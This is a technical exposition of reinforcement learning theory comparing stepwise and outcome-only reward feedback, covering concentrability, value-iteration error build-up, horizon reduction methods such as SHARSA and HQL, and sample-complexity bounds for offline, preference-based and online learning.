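On the 20-step chain, suppose the data come from choosing each action by coin flip, and π always takes the right action. At each step, the right action has probability 1 under π and 1/2 in the data, so state-action concentrability is 2. The perfect trajectory has probability 1 under π and 2⁻²⁰ under coin flips, so trajectory concentrability is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. In 10,000 random attempts, the right action appears about 5,000 times at each step, but the chance that any attempt is perfect is about 1%.

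The small number depends on a state that forgets the past.

| What the state contains | State-action | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| Step number and mistake flag | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Step number and running total | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

If the state includes a mistake flag or a running total, choosing actions by coin flip reaches the perfect policy's state at step 20 with probability 1/2¹⁹, and also takes the right action there with probability 1/2²⁰. Moving an additive reward to the end and adding the running total to the state can therefore make coverage far worse, even though the best policy stays the same. Jia and colleagues prove that a learner can avoid this problem for additive goals, because it needs only state-action coverage even when it is given only total rewards.

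### Where the time of reward enters

These bounds depend on the horizon or discount, coverage, and the size of the fitting errors, but have no term for when rewards arrive. If the state description stays the same, reward timing can matter only through the fitting errors, which it can affect in three ways.

The size of the errors can depend on the scale of the values. Multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing, since the values, the errors and the loss all grow together. But moving rewards to different steps changes the range of values at particular steps. At the last step of the additive chain, a stepwise reward is 0 or 0.05, while a total given at the end lies between 0 and 1. A network whose error is 1% of the range would be off by 0.0005 with the stepwise reward and by 0.01 with the late one. Both errors are small next to the gap of 0.05 between the actions. But on a chain of 100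 steps, the gap is only 0.01, the same size as the error with the late reward.

The second is what the learner's functions can represent. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) points to known examples in which value iteration diverges even though the function class contains the optimal values exactly. A simple case has two states, A and B, and a function with one adjustable number w that gives A the value w and B the value 2w. All rewards are zero and both states lead to B, so the true values are zero, which w = 0 represents exactly. One round of value iteration gives both states the target 2γw, and the least-squares fit to those targets is w = 1.2γw. With γ = 0.99, each round multiplies w by 1.188, so a starting value of 1 grows to about 5,500 in 50 rounds.

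The function class contains the correct value function but not the targets used to find it. Munos and Szepesvári measure this problem with the inherent Bellman error. Each function in the class has a one-step target, which the class can fit with some minimum error, and the inherent Bellman error is the largest of these minimum errors. It is infinite in the two-state case because the misfit grows with w. Researchers call a class Bellman complete if this error is zero.

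The target includes the reward, so the function class must be able to represent both the reward and the value of what follows. This can favour either outcome or stepwise rewards. A reward that is zero until the end is easy to represent, while a detailed stepwise reward may not be. But when the reward is a total given at the end, a network can represent the values only if its input includes the running total.

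The third is the regression error in each round. In Munos's analysis, the learner samples N states and draws M next states for each action. The error of one round has three parts: one comes from the function class, one shrinks as N grows, and one shrinks as 1/√M. For least-squares fits, the bound on the part that depends on N shrinks only as the fourth root of N, so halving that bound takes 16 times as many states. Noisier targets need more data to reach the same accuracy, which is the disadvantage of learning from totals on the chain. Munos and Szepesvári also find that the learner can reuse the same samples in every round without serious harm, and that reuse can be more efficient when γ is close to 1.

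The number of rounds K also matters, through a term that shrinks as γᴷ. As in one-step TD, a reward 1,000 steps away needs 1,000 rounds to reach the start. With γ = 0.99, it is discounted to only 0.00004 of its original value by that point, so a learner that stops before then loses almost nothing.

### Errors in a learned model

Some learners estimate the rewards and transition probabilities themselves and then plan inside this learned model. The simulation lemma, a standard result, shows how the model's errors affect the predicted value of a policy π. Write r̂ and P̂ for the learned rewards and transitions, and V̂ for values computed in the model. Then

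V̂(start) − V(start) = Σₕ E[ (r̂ₕ − rₕ) + (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁ ]

The expectation is over the states and actions that occur when π runs in the real task. The second term is the average next value under the learned transitions minus the average under the true ones. The lemma follows from comparing the model with reality at step 1, using the model's values for what follows, and then doing the same at each later step. The intermediate values cancel, leaving one reward error and one transition error per step.

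Suppose the rewards are off by at most ε_r, the learned transitions give any event a probability within ε_P of the truth, and values lie between 0 and V_max. The predicted value is then off by at most

H × (ε_r + ε_P × V_max)

For a 100-step task with returns scaled to 1, a transition error of 0.001 can contribute up to 0.1. If each step instead gives a reward of up to 1, V_max is 100 and the same error can contribute up to 10, which is again a tenth of the largest possible return.

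Giving an additive reward at the end does not change the transition term. The reward accumulated so far raises the value of every possible next state by the same amount, and this cancels because P̂ and P each sum to 1. A learner that plans for 100 steps with bad transition estimates will be wrong under either reward. The choice of reward affects only the reward term, which contains 100 small errors with stepwise rewards and one larger error with an outcome reward.

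### A hundred small errors or one large one

Suppose a 100-step task has a maximum return of 1, with each step worth 0.01. If a learned stepwise reward is off by 0.001 at each step and a learned outcome reward is off by 0.1 for the whole attempt, both are off by 10% of what they measure.

If the step errors all have the same sign, they add up to 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the stepwise reward has no advantage. If they are independent with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.001, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √100 × 0.001 = 0.01, a tenth of the outcome reward's error. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of step errors removes much of this advantage, raising the typical total from 0.01 to 0.033.

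The same arithmetic applies to values learned by bootstrapping. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava et al., 2026) analyses a chain of states under a fixed policy with no randomness. The residual at each step is the value estimate minus its one-step target, and the paper shows that the error in a value equals the sum of the residuals from that step to the end. The error at the start therefore grows as √H if the residuals are independent and as H if they all have the same sign. Training minimises each residual separately, so the training loss can be small even when the values of early states are badly wrong.

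A network can easily produce residuals of the same sign. In an example from Xu and colleagues, every reward is negative and the network's estimates shrink slightly towards zero, which makes every residual positive. Discounting limits the build-up to roughly the last 1/(1 − γ) steps. A fully converged table with one entry per state has no residuals, but networks with limited capacity and training do.

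### Why optimisation finds systematic errors

The figure of 0.01 for independent errors applies to a policy chosen without looking at the learned rewards. Training selects a policy because it scores well on the learned rewards, so the figure has to be calculated differently for a trained policy.

Suppose each of the 100 steps offers ten equally good actions, and the learned reward for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.001. If a policy always picks the same numbered action, its positive and negative errors mostly cancel. A policy that picks the action with the highest learned reward gets the largest of ten errors at every step, which averages about 0.0015. Over 100 steps, its total learned reward is about 0.15 too high, because selecting the highest reward turns independent errors into a systematic upward bias.

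The overestimate does no harm here because the actions are equally good. But if one action at each step is better than the other nine by 0.001, the same size as a typical error, the policy picks that action only about a third of the time and loses about 0.066 over the whole attempt.

Outcome errors are subject to the same kind of selection, because picking the highest-scoring attempt favours attempts that the outcome model overrates. If the model's errors are independent across attempts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good attempts is overrated by about 0.32 on average. Real models make similar errors on similar attempts, so the exact figure will differ, but the selection still favours overrated attempts.

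Two features of reinforcement learning make this worse. First, value iteration takes a maximum over actions in every round, so overestimates enter the targets and pass back to earlier states. Munos and Szepesvári attribute the slow rate at which their error bound shrinks with data, compared with the best rates for ordinary regression, to this bias from taking the maximum of noisy averages. Second, the policy changes as it improves and may reach states that are rare in the data, where the estimates are worst and the concentrability coefficient is large.

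### A billion transitions and a long chain of backups

The bounds describe the worst case. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested how much long horizons hurt in practice, and whether more data helps. It used four difficult simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes, solving two versions of the "Lights Out" button puzzle, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents learned only from recorded attempts, with up to one billion transitions per task, 1,000 times the usual amount. The reward depended only on whether the agent had reached the goal. To isolate decision-making, the experiments gave agents exact positions instead of images and used recorded behaviour that covered the skills each task needed.

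None of four standard methods solved all the tasks. SAC+BC, which learns values by one-step TD and keeps its policy close to the data, succeeded 17% of the time on the 20-button puzzle with one million transitions and 16% with one billion. A network 35 times larger helped on some tasks but solved none of them fully. Neither longer training nor seven other changes to the method fixed the problem. The same methods generally did well on easier versions with fewer cubes or buttons.

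Park and colleagues then shortened the horizon in two ways. The first uses 25 or 50 real steps in each value target before bootstrapping. The second splits the policy into one part that chooses a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and another that chooses actions to reach it. Their method, SHARSA, does both, and double SHARSA also uses learned values to choose the low-level actions. The table gives success rates with one billion transitions.

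| Method | What it shortens | 20-button puzzle | 24-button puzzle | Eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | Nothing | 16% | 16% | 0% |
| SAC+BC with multi-step targets | Value backups | 71% | 36% | 0% |
| Two-level imitation | Policy | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| SHARSA | Both | 96% | 71% | 21% |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 98% | 72% | 16% |

Multi-step targets alone raised success from 16% to 71% on one puzzle and from 16% to 36% on the other, with the same network size and reward. This is good evidence that long chains of backups were limiting the learner's performance. On the eight-cube task, multi-step targets did not help, and two-level imitation, which learns no values, did best, which suggests a different obstacle. More data did not always help on this task either, as SHARSA's success rate fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with one billion.

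In a smaller experiment, Park and colleagues measured the value errors directly using a "combination lock", where the right action at each state moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end, so the true values are known. They compared one-step and 64-step Q-learning on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. The two had similar training errors, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the truth, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

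Errors still accumulate in the lock even though it gives a reward at every step, because the reward is the same for both actions. The learner has to identify the right action from the estimated value of the next state, which depends on the whole sequence of estimates after it. A stepwise reward shortens that sequence only if it differs between good and bad actions, as it does on the additive chain.

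### The price of shorter chains

Multi-step targets have a cost when the data come from a worse policy than the one being learned. The target then includes the consequences of the recorded mistakes. Xu and colleagues combine this cost with the build-up of residuals in an approximate formula for the error at the start:

error² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

Here n is the number of real steps in each target, L is the average squared residual, and A is the average advantage of the recorded actions, which is negative when they are worse than the target policy's. This example assumes that H = 1,000 and that L = 0.01 for every n. If the recorded actions are as good as the target policy's, A is 0, and raising n from 1 to 100 cuts the error from 3.2 to 0.32. If they are worse by 0.003 on average, the error is 3.2 for n = 1, 2.7 for n = 2 and 3.0 for n = 100, so using 100 real steps is barely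 better than using one.

Their method, HQL, compares each recorded action with several alternatives generated by a model of the behaviour in the data. If the recorded action's current estimated value is at least as high as the best alternative's, the target continues through that action for another step. Otherwise, HQL bootstraps at that point.

On combination locks with clean data, the one-step learner's error grew about a thousandfold as the lock went from 512 to 4,096 states. The 64-step learner avoided this, but it failed when even 0.2% of the later actions in each recording were wrong. HQL had a lower error than both at every length. On six groups of robot tasks, HQL succeeded 74% of the time on average, against 49% for the best ordinary TD method, which used 8-step targets.

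HQL achieved its gain with mostly short targets. Of these targets, 77% used one real step, 17% used two, and none used more than six of the 16 available. So a learner may benefit more from choosing the right places to extend a target than from extending every target a long way. HQL also relies on the value estimates it is meant to correct, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation.

*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) argues that a fixed backup length stabilizes long-range values but hides important short-range decisions, which can trap the learner in a poor policy. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) measures errors in estimated distances between states that are at least half the task apart. Training the estimates used as targets before the estimates that depend on them kept these errors lower. With a random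 training order, the learner more often bootstrapped from estimates that were not ready.

Cutting the horizon can also remove information that more data cannot restore. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a learner restricted to fixed-length segments may be unable to tell optimal policies from worse ones, even in simple deterministic tasks with unlimited data. The timing of rewards directly affects this loss. Suppose a learner divides records from the additive chain into separate five-step segments and does not bootstrap beyond them. With a reward of 1/20 for each right action, the learner can identify the right actions in every segment. If the total is given at the end instead, the first three segments contain no reward, and the last contains the total without the 15 earlier actions that helped produce it. The learner then cannot find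 the right actions for those 15 steps.

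## What is lost when offline data record only outcomes

Records of past decisions often include the final result but not the reward for each step. A game server, for example, may store every move and the final score, but not the points each move earned. Offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed set of such records, without trying anything new. If the score is a sum of step rewards, a learner can work out from enough totals which steps earned them. The question is how many more records this takes than learning from step rewards directly.

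### Why totals seemed to need whole trajectories

A learner can fit a step reward function r̂ whose sums match the recorded totals. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) describes a least-squares method that minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and recorded totals. It uses the states and actions that occurred, so errors in the learner's model of the transitions do not distort the reward estimates. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (2022) applies the idea to offline data and bounds the error in the learned step rewards.

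A good fit to the recorded totals may not carry over to a new policy. In the recorded attempts, overestimates at some steps can cancel underestimates at others, and a new policy may combine the steps differently. The simplest guarantee limits the average squared error in the totals under the new policy to the average in the data multiplied by a factor called trajectory concentrability. For the perfect policy on the 20-step chain with coin-flip data, that factor is about a million. A learner with stepwise labels can check each step separately, so its guarantee depends only on state-action concentrability, which is 2. By this reasoning, outcome labels could require exponentially more data.

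Judging from the chain, this is too pessimistic. If the recorded totals are exact, each one depends on only 21 unknown numbers: the total for always taking action 0, and the change from switching to action 1 at each of the 20 steps. Twenty-one suitably varied attempts therefore determine the return of every policy, including the perfect one, even though none of the attempts is likely to be perfect.

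The learned rewards can still be wrong at individual steps. For example, adding 0.01 to the rewards for both actions at step 3 and subtracting 0.01 from both at step 4 leaves every trajectory's total reward the same, so this error can't be detected from the data. The error is harmless because it doesn't change any policy's return either.

### Filling in the missing rewards

Jia and colleagues turn this idea into a general method with four steps:

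1. Split the outcome data into two equal halves.
2. On the first half, choose from a set of candidate reward functions, called R, the one whose sums best fit the totals by least squares.
3. On the second half, use the chosen function r̂ to fill in a reward for every step.
4. Run any offline algorithm that expects step rewards.

Their first theorem assumes that R contains the true reward function, and that every total is exact and lies between 0 and 1. With n recorded attempts, every policy π then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

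|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ c × H^(3/2) × √(C_sa(π) × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here J_r̂(π) is the expected return of π under the learned rewards, C_sa(π) is its state-action concentrability, |R| is the number of candidate functions, and c is a constant. The bound does not depend on trajectory concentrability. If the algorithm in step 4 produces a policy whose return is within ε_alg of the best possible under the rewards it receives, the policy's true loss is at most ε_alg plus a term of the same form.

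That added term contains the largest C_sa of any policy the algorithm might choose. The learned rewards r̂ are fixed before the algorithm runs, and the algorithm may choose a policy because r̂ overestimates its rewards, so the data must cover every candidate policy.

A variant in the paper's appendix needs the data to cover only the best policy. It keeps every model of the rewards and transitions that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one, then picks the policy whose lowest return under any of these models is highest. This approach, called pessimism, gives a low rating to policies that the data barely cover, because at least one of the remaining models usually predicts a bad result for them.

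### Why errors cannot hide in the totals

The theorem rests on what Jia and colleagues call the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. Let f(s, a) be the error of r̂ at one step, and f(τ) its sum over a trajectory. Then

E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ c × H³ × C_sa(π) × E_data[f(τ)²]

A two-step task shows why state-action coverage can be enough. At each step, the learner chooses L or R. Suppose the estimated reward r̂ is 0.3 too high for L at step 1 and 0.3 too low for L at step 2, so the errors cancel when the learner chooses L twice. If the choices in the data were made by coin flips, half the attempts include L exactly once. Their predicted totals are off by 0.3, so the error shows up in the least-squares loss.

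The error stays hidden only if the data always pair L with L and R with R. A policy that sees only the current state can produce such data only if it makes the same choice in every attempt or the state at step 2 shows what the first action was. In either case, the data lack a state-action pair that a new policy would need to choose L and then R, so state-action coverage has already failed.

The proof extends this argument to H steps. Once an attempt reaches a state s that is common in the data, what happens next does not depend on how it got there. If the error accumulated before s varied a lot between attempts, the error after s could not vary to cancel it, and many totals would be wrong. So if the errors in the totals are small, the error before s must stay close to some number b(s), and the error after s must stay close to −b(s).

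States without this property must be rare in the data, because each visit to one has a substantial chance of producing a large error in the total. The new policy visits any state at most C_sa times as often as that state appears in the data, so it rarely visits these states either.

In an attempt that visits only well-behaved states, the error at each step is close to b(next state) − b(current state). When these errors are summed, the intermediate values of b cancel, and b is zero at the start and the end, so the total error is a sum of at most H small deviations. The errors can therefore move reward from one step to another, as happened with 0.01 on the chain, but they cannot greatly change a policy's return.

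The H³ in the lemma has two sources. A badly behaved state could occur at any of H steps, which contributes one factor of H. The H deviations can also add up, which contributes H² after squaring. The constant in the proof is 7,425, so the lemma is better evidence of how the amount of data needed grows than of how many attempts a real task requires.

The argument also requires that all the data come from one policy that chooses actions using only the current state, so it can fail when records are pooled. Suppose half the attempts come from an operator who always chooses L and then L, half come from another who always chooses R and then R, and the state at step 2 does not include the first action. The errors of 0.3 then cancel in every recorded total, however much data there is. Yet the policy "L, then R" has a state-action concentrability of only 2, and r̂ overestimates its value by 0.3. Adding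 the operator's identity to the state would make the argument valid again, but the data would then not cover this policy.

### A learner for noisy totals

Real scores are often noisy. Ren and Xie require only that the label equal the true total on average. In their setting, each step's average reward lies between 0 and 1, so totals and labels lie between 0 and H. Their algorithm, OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic), learns step rewards r and value estimates f together, instead of fixing the rewards first. In each round, it chooses the r and f that minimise

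(estimated gain of the current policy over the recorded actions) + β × (Bellman error of f under r) + β × (squared error of r's totals)

The last two terms keep r and f consistent with the data. The Bellman term subtracts the smallest error any available value function can achieve, so randomness in the next state does not count as error. The gain term makes OPAC pessimistic. Among the pairs of r and f that fit the data about equally well, OPAC favours the one under which the current policy looks worst.

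OPAC then raises the probability of actions with high values under f and begins the next round. After K rounds, it has K policies. For each new attempt, it picks one at random and follows it to the end. Records of OPAC's behaviour would therefore be the kind of pooled data for which the lemma fails.

With enough rounds and function classes that fit exactly, OPAC's loss is at most of order

H² × √(C_sa(π*) / n)

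where π* is the best policy. To lose no more than ε, it therefore needs about H⁴ × C_sa(π*) / ε² attempts, leaving out constants and logarithms.

### A chain where one label per attempt is expensive

Ren and Xie also prove a lower bound of order H⁴/ε² for any method that uses only such labels. Their hard case is a chain like the one used so far. The right action has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the wrong one (1 − Δ)/2, where the gap Δ is small. The data come from coin flips. Each attempt's label is H with probability (total / H) and 0 otherwise, so it is correct on average but very noisy, with a standard deviation of about H/2.

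A short calculation gives the same rate. To find the right action at one step, a learner can compare the average label after each action. The averages should differ by Δ, but after n attempts the noise in the difference is about H/√n, so the learner needs roughly (H/Δ)² attempts. If it cannot tell the actions apart, it loses on the order of HΔ over the whole attempt. The hardest gap for a target loss of ε is therefore about ε/H, and setting Δ to this value gives H⁴/ε².

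Ren and Xie conclude that learning from outcome labels takes H times as many attempts as learning from stepwise labels. For stepwise labels, they cite an earlier lower bound of H³/ε² attempts, but they do not give a matching upper bound in their setting. In their literature review, they describe the best rate for model-based offline learning as settled, but they do not state the rate or extend it to the general function classes that OPAC uses. If stepwise learners need more than H³/ε² attempts, outcome labels increase the number of attempts by a factor smaller than H.

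### Comparing the results on one scale

The two papers measure loss on different scales. Jia and colleagues limit the whole return to 1, while Ren and Xie allow up to 1 per step and H in total. A loss of ε on the larger scale is a loss of ε/H on the smaller one, so Jia and colleagues' requirement of H³/ε² becomes H³/(ε/H)² = H⁵/ε². The table gives each result for 20 steps and a loss of 2 out of a possible 20, omitting constants, logarithms and concentrability.

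| Result | Labels | Attempts | H = 20, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, Jia and colleagues | Exact totals | H⁵/ε² | 800,000 |
| Upper bound for OPAC, Ren and Xie | Noisy totals | H⁴/ε² | 40,000 |
| Lower bound, Ren and Xie | Noisy totals | H⁴/ε² | 40,000 |
| Lower bound they cite | Step rewards | H³/ε² | 2,000 |

Comparing 40,000 with 2,000 shows the extra factor of 20, but neither figure is a forecast of how many attempts are needed. With its constant included, the lower bound for noisy totals would be 0.04 attempts, and the proof formally requires a slightly longer chain. Comparing average labels on the hard chain would need about 1,200 attempts in the worst case.

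The omitted logarithms also matter. They include log|R|, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The hard chain has 2ᴴ of these, so log|R| is proportional to H. OPAC's analysis uses a sharper version of the lemma, from Yuan and colleagues, with H in place of H³. With that version, fitting the rewards takes about H³ × log|R| / ε² attempts, or H⁴/ε² on the hard chain, which matches the lower bound. But estimating values adds terms with similar logarithms, which raise OPAC's full bound on this chain to H⁵/ε². The upper and lower bounds therefore match only if these logarithms count as minor factors.

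Jia and colleagues compare their H⁵/ε² with H²/ε² for ARMOR, an offline method that uses step rewards. ARMOR's figure is below the H³/ε² lower bound for such methods, but the two don't contradict each other because ARMOR's figure also leaves out the logarithm of the number of candidate models, which can grow with H.

### How much of the cost comes from noise

In this table, a noisy step reward is either 0 or 1. The single label on the hard chain is worse than a sum of 20 such rewards because it is one random draw between 0 and 20. The same comparison of averages shows how much is lost with each kind of label.

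| What the data record | Noise in each label | Attempts | H = 20, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each noisy step reward | 0.5 | H²/ε² | 100 |
| The sum of the noisy step rewards | √H / 2 | H³/ε² | 2,000 |
| One draw of 0 or H | H / 2 | H⁴/ε² | 40,000 |
| The exact average total | None | H + 1 | 21 |

On this chain, adding up the step rewards multiplies the data needed by H, and replacing the sum with a single random draw multiplies it by H again. Stepwise labels need only H²/ε² here, so the stepwise lower bound of H³/ε² must come from a harder task. The overall gap of one factor of H is between the worst case for stepwise labels and a different worst case for outcome labels, so the gap on a particular task can be larger or smaller.

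Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor to compressing H signals into one label. The calculation suggests that the precision of labels matters as much as their number. A designer who can record only one number per attempt may need far less data with a detailed score than with a noisy pass or fail label that has the same average.

### When the function classes do not fit

So far, OPAC's bound has assumed perfect function classes. When the value functions fit only approximately, the bound gains three terms:

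√(H × C_sa × ε_F) + √(H × C_sa × ε_FF) + H × √ε_F

ε_F measures how far the class is from containing the true values, and ε_FF measures how far it is from Bellman completeness. Both are squared errors. Collecting more data does not reduce any of the three terms.

Suppose both square roots are 0.1, on a task with 20 steps and a concentrability of 2. Ignoring constants again, the terms add up to about 0.63 + 0.63 + 2 = 3.26 out of a possible 20. With a concentrability of 200, the sum is about 15. A longer task also makes the sum a larger fraction of the possible total if the errors grow with the range of the values. With 80 steps, a concentrability of 2 and errors of 0.4, which are the same fraction of the range as before, the sum is about 42 out of 80.

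Stepwise methods have similar terms, as the bounds in the previous section showed. Outcome labels add the requirement that the set R contain the true step rewards, and the theorem does not cover the case where R contains only a close approximation. The sharper lemma gives a rough estimate of the error in that case. If the best function in R predicts totals with a typical error of 0.5, its estimate of a policy's return can be off by up to √(20 × 2) × 0.5 ≈ 3.2.

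Enlarging R makes it more likely to contain the true reward function, but it also requires value functions that can represent more targets. OPAC's analysis requires Bellman completeness for every candidate reward function in R, while a learner that sees the step rewards needs it only for the true rewards.

### When the state contains the whole history

These results also assume that the goal is a sum and that the data are collected before learning begins. Ren and Xie show that an all-or-nothing goal can require exponentially many attempts even when state-action concentrability is 2. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an exponential gap between outcome and stepwise feedback can also arise when the learner collects its own data.

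Even with an additive goal and fixed data, the guarantees are limited by how well the data cover the possible states and actions. Good coverage is much easier to get with a compact state, such as a robot's position and speed, than with one that records the past.

When a language model writes one token at a time, the state is usually all the text so far, so the last state and action contain the entire trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action concentrability then essentially becomes trajectory concentrability. If a new policy makes every token in an answer 10% more likely than the old policy, the ratio of the new policy's probability for the whole answer to the old policy's is 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 for 100 tokens and more than 10⁴¹ for 1,000.

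Stepwise guarantees worsen too, because they also depend on state-action coverage. The theorem still shows that outcome labels are not much worse than stepwise labels in this setting, but only because neither has a useful guarantee. This weakens Jia and colleagues' suggestion, made with language models in mind, that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms and not from a shortage of information in the data. Their theorem supports this for tasks with compact states, but it provides little evidence about token-by-token reasoning.

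Outcome labels may still work well for language models. Concentrability treats two texts that differ by one comma as unrelated, but a trained reward model may score them almost identically. Ren and Xie note that coverage could instead be measured only against the functions the learner considers. For instance, if a reward model's scores depend mainly on whether a line contains an arithmetic mistake, the data may need to cover the relevant kinds of mistake but not every possible text. How much outcome data is enough then depends on how well the reward model generalises, which these theorems do not measure.

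### Preferences between attempts

Sometimes the data do not even include a score, only a judgement about which of two attempts is better. Both papers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring attempt 1 depends on the difference in total reward:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(R₁ − R₂)))

A larger γ means more consistent judgements. The learner chooses the step rewards that make the recorded preferences most likely, instead of using the least-squares fit. It cannot detect a constant added to every total from preferences alone, but such a constant does not change which policy is best.

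Ren and Xie obtain the same leading rate as before, H² × √(C_sa/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on γ and H. With H = 20, their formula multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 1,900 when γ = 0.1 and by nearly a billion when γ = 1. When one attempt is much better than the other, it almost always wins, so the result reveals little about the size of the difference. The formula assumes the least informative comparisons possible, and pairs with similar totals would reveal more. Jia and colleagues have a similar exponential factor in their bound, which they attribute to the Bradley–Terry model rather than to a weakness in their proof.

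They also analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Earlier analyses mostly relied on trajectory coverage, which theirs replaces with state-action coverage in the main rate. However, it still assumes a limit on how much more or less likely the new policy can make any whole trajectory. The improvement applies mainly to tasks with compact states, such as robot control, and not to language models trained token by token.

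## Where outcome-only feedback becomes exponentially harder

Learning from recorded outcomes takes only moderately more data than learning from recorded step rewards if the records cover the useful actions and the goal is a sum of rewards over steps. But a learner that collects its own data may never try the actions that would expose its errors, and a goal that is not a sum can make almost every outcome label the same. The number of attempts needed can then grow exponentially.

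### Exploring when there are few states

Regret is a common measure for a learner that collects its own data. It is the total return the learner loses over K attempts compared with always following the best policy. If regret grows as √K, the average loss per attempt shrinks as 1/√K.

Outcome feedback costs little when a task has few states and actions, and *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* shows why. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy visits state s and takes action a. Then

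J(π) = sum over all s and a of d(s, a) × r(s, a)

The return is linear in the SA unknown rewards, one for each combination of the S states and A actions, so each attempt gives one noisy linear equation about them. This makes the task a linear bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks a vector and sees a noisy weighted sum of its entries.

The paper's optimistic learner estimates the rewards by least squares and adds a bonus for patterns of visits that past attempts have not tested well. With known transitions, its regret is at most of order SAH√K, but finding the best policy with the bonus is computationally hard. A faster version replaces the bonus with random noise added to the estimated rewards, which multiplies the regret bound by √(SA), or about 6 on the 20-step chain.

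*Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the regret to order √(SAH³K), which is nearly optimal when K is large. For step rewards, *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives the best possible rate as √(HSAT), which equals √(SAH²K) because the total number of steps T is HK. Outcome feedback therefore multiplies regret by √H and the number of attempts needed to reach a given average loss by H. On the offline chain, adding up noisy step rewards also multiplied the data needed by H.

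Regret stays polynomial even if an adversary changes the losses before every attempt. For that case, *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives a regret upper bound of order √(H⁴SAK) when transitions are known, and a matching lower bound.

If one total per attempt is enough, several subtotals might not help much. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each attempt into m equal segments and give the learner the sum of rewards in each. They find that increasing m barely reduces regret. This is compatible with the factor of H above. Their bounds are nearly tight in H and m but not in the number of states and actions, and on a chain the number of states grows with H, so the looseness in the number of states may hide a factor of H.

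### Optimism in larger tasks

Most tasks have too many states to list. Chen, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a learner that searches a set of candidate reward functions and a set of candidate value functions. In each round it chooses the reward function r and value function f that maximise

λ × (value of the starting state under f) − (Bellman error of f under r) − (squared error of r's totals)

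The number λ sets the weight on optimism. This learner chooses estimates that make the best achievable return look high, whereas OPAC, the offline method for additive goals, chooses estimates that make its current policy look bad. If the optimistic estimates are right, the resulting policy is good, and if not, following it produces data that reveal the error.

Each round uses H attempts. In attempt h, the learner follows the new policy for h steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy. On the additive chain, attempts h and h + 1 use different policies only at step h + 1, so comparing their average totals isolates that step's contribution.

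With totals between 0 and 1, the learner needs on the order of

C_cov × H³ / ε²

attempts to come within ε of the best return. This leaves out logarithms and the size of the function classes. C_cov is the coverability of the task, the smallest state-action concentrability that any single data distribution could achieve for all the policies considered. The learner does not need to know that distribution or have data from it.

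On the 20-step chain, coverability equals the largest number of state-action pairs that different policies can reach at any one step.

| What the state contains | Coverability |
|---|---|
| Step number | 2 |
| Step number and mistake flag | 4 |
| Step number and running total | 40 |
| Whole history | 1,048,576 |

With coin-flip data, concentrability was over a million for both the mistake flag and the running total. A learner that chooses its own actions can build up a perfect record step by step, but this exploration does not improve the guarantee when the state contains the whole history.

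Chen and colleagues compare their result with GOLF, a similar optimistic method that uses step rewards. Learning from outcome feedback takes about H times as many attempts, so they call the two kinds of feedback almost statistically equivalent when coverability is bounded.

The guarantee is sensitive to imperfect function classes. If the best available functions are off by at most ε_app at any state, the bound on the loss gains a term of order C_cov × H² × ε_app, which more data cannot reduce. For the chain with only the step number as its state, C_cov × H² is 2 × 20² = 800. An error of 0.001 could add 0.8 to the bound, while the total return is at most 1. This is an upper limit, and the paper does not prove that errors must grow this much.

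A simpler method works when transitions are deterministic. The reward for a step then equals the value of the action minus the value of the next state, so a value function implies a total reward for every attempt. The learner can fit these totals to the observed totals without a separate reward function. The multiplier on the approximation error falls to C_cov × H, or 40 on the chain, but the number of attempts needed for the guarantee rises from order H³ to order H⁴.

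### Why fitting the reward first can fail

With offline data, a learner can fit a reward function to the totals and then estimate values from it. Chen and colleagues give a two-step example in which this order fails for a learner that explores. There are two candidate reward functions:

| Reward function | Step 1, either action | Step 2, action 1 | Step 2, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
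| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both functions correctly predict a total of 0.39 when the learner takes action 2 at the second step. If the learner settles on the false function, action 2 looks better, so it keeps taking action 2 and the totals keep matching the prediction. It never tries action 1, which would give 0.40 instead of the 0.38 that the false function predicts, so it gets 0.01 less than it could in every attempt.

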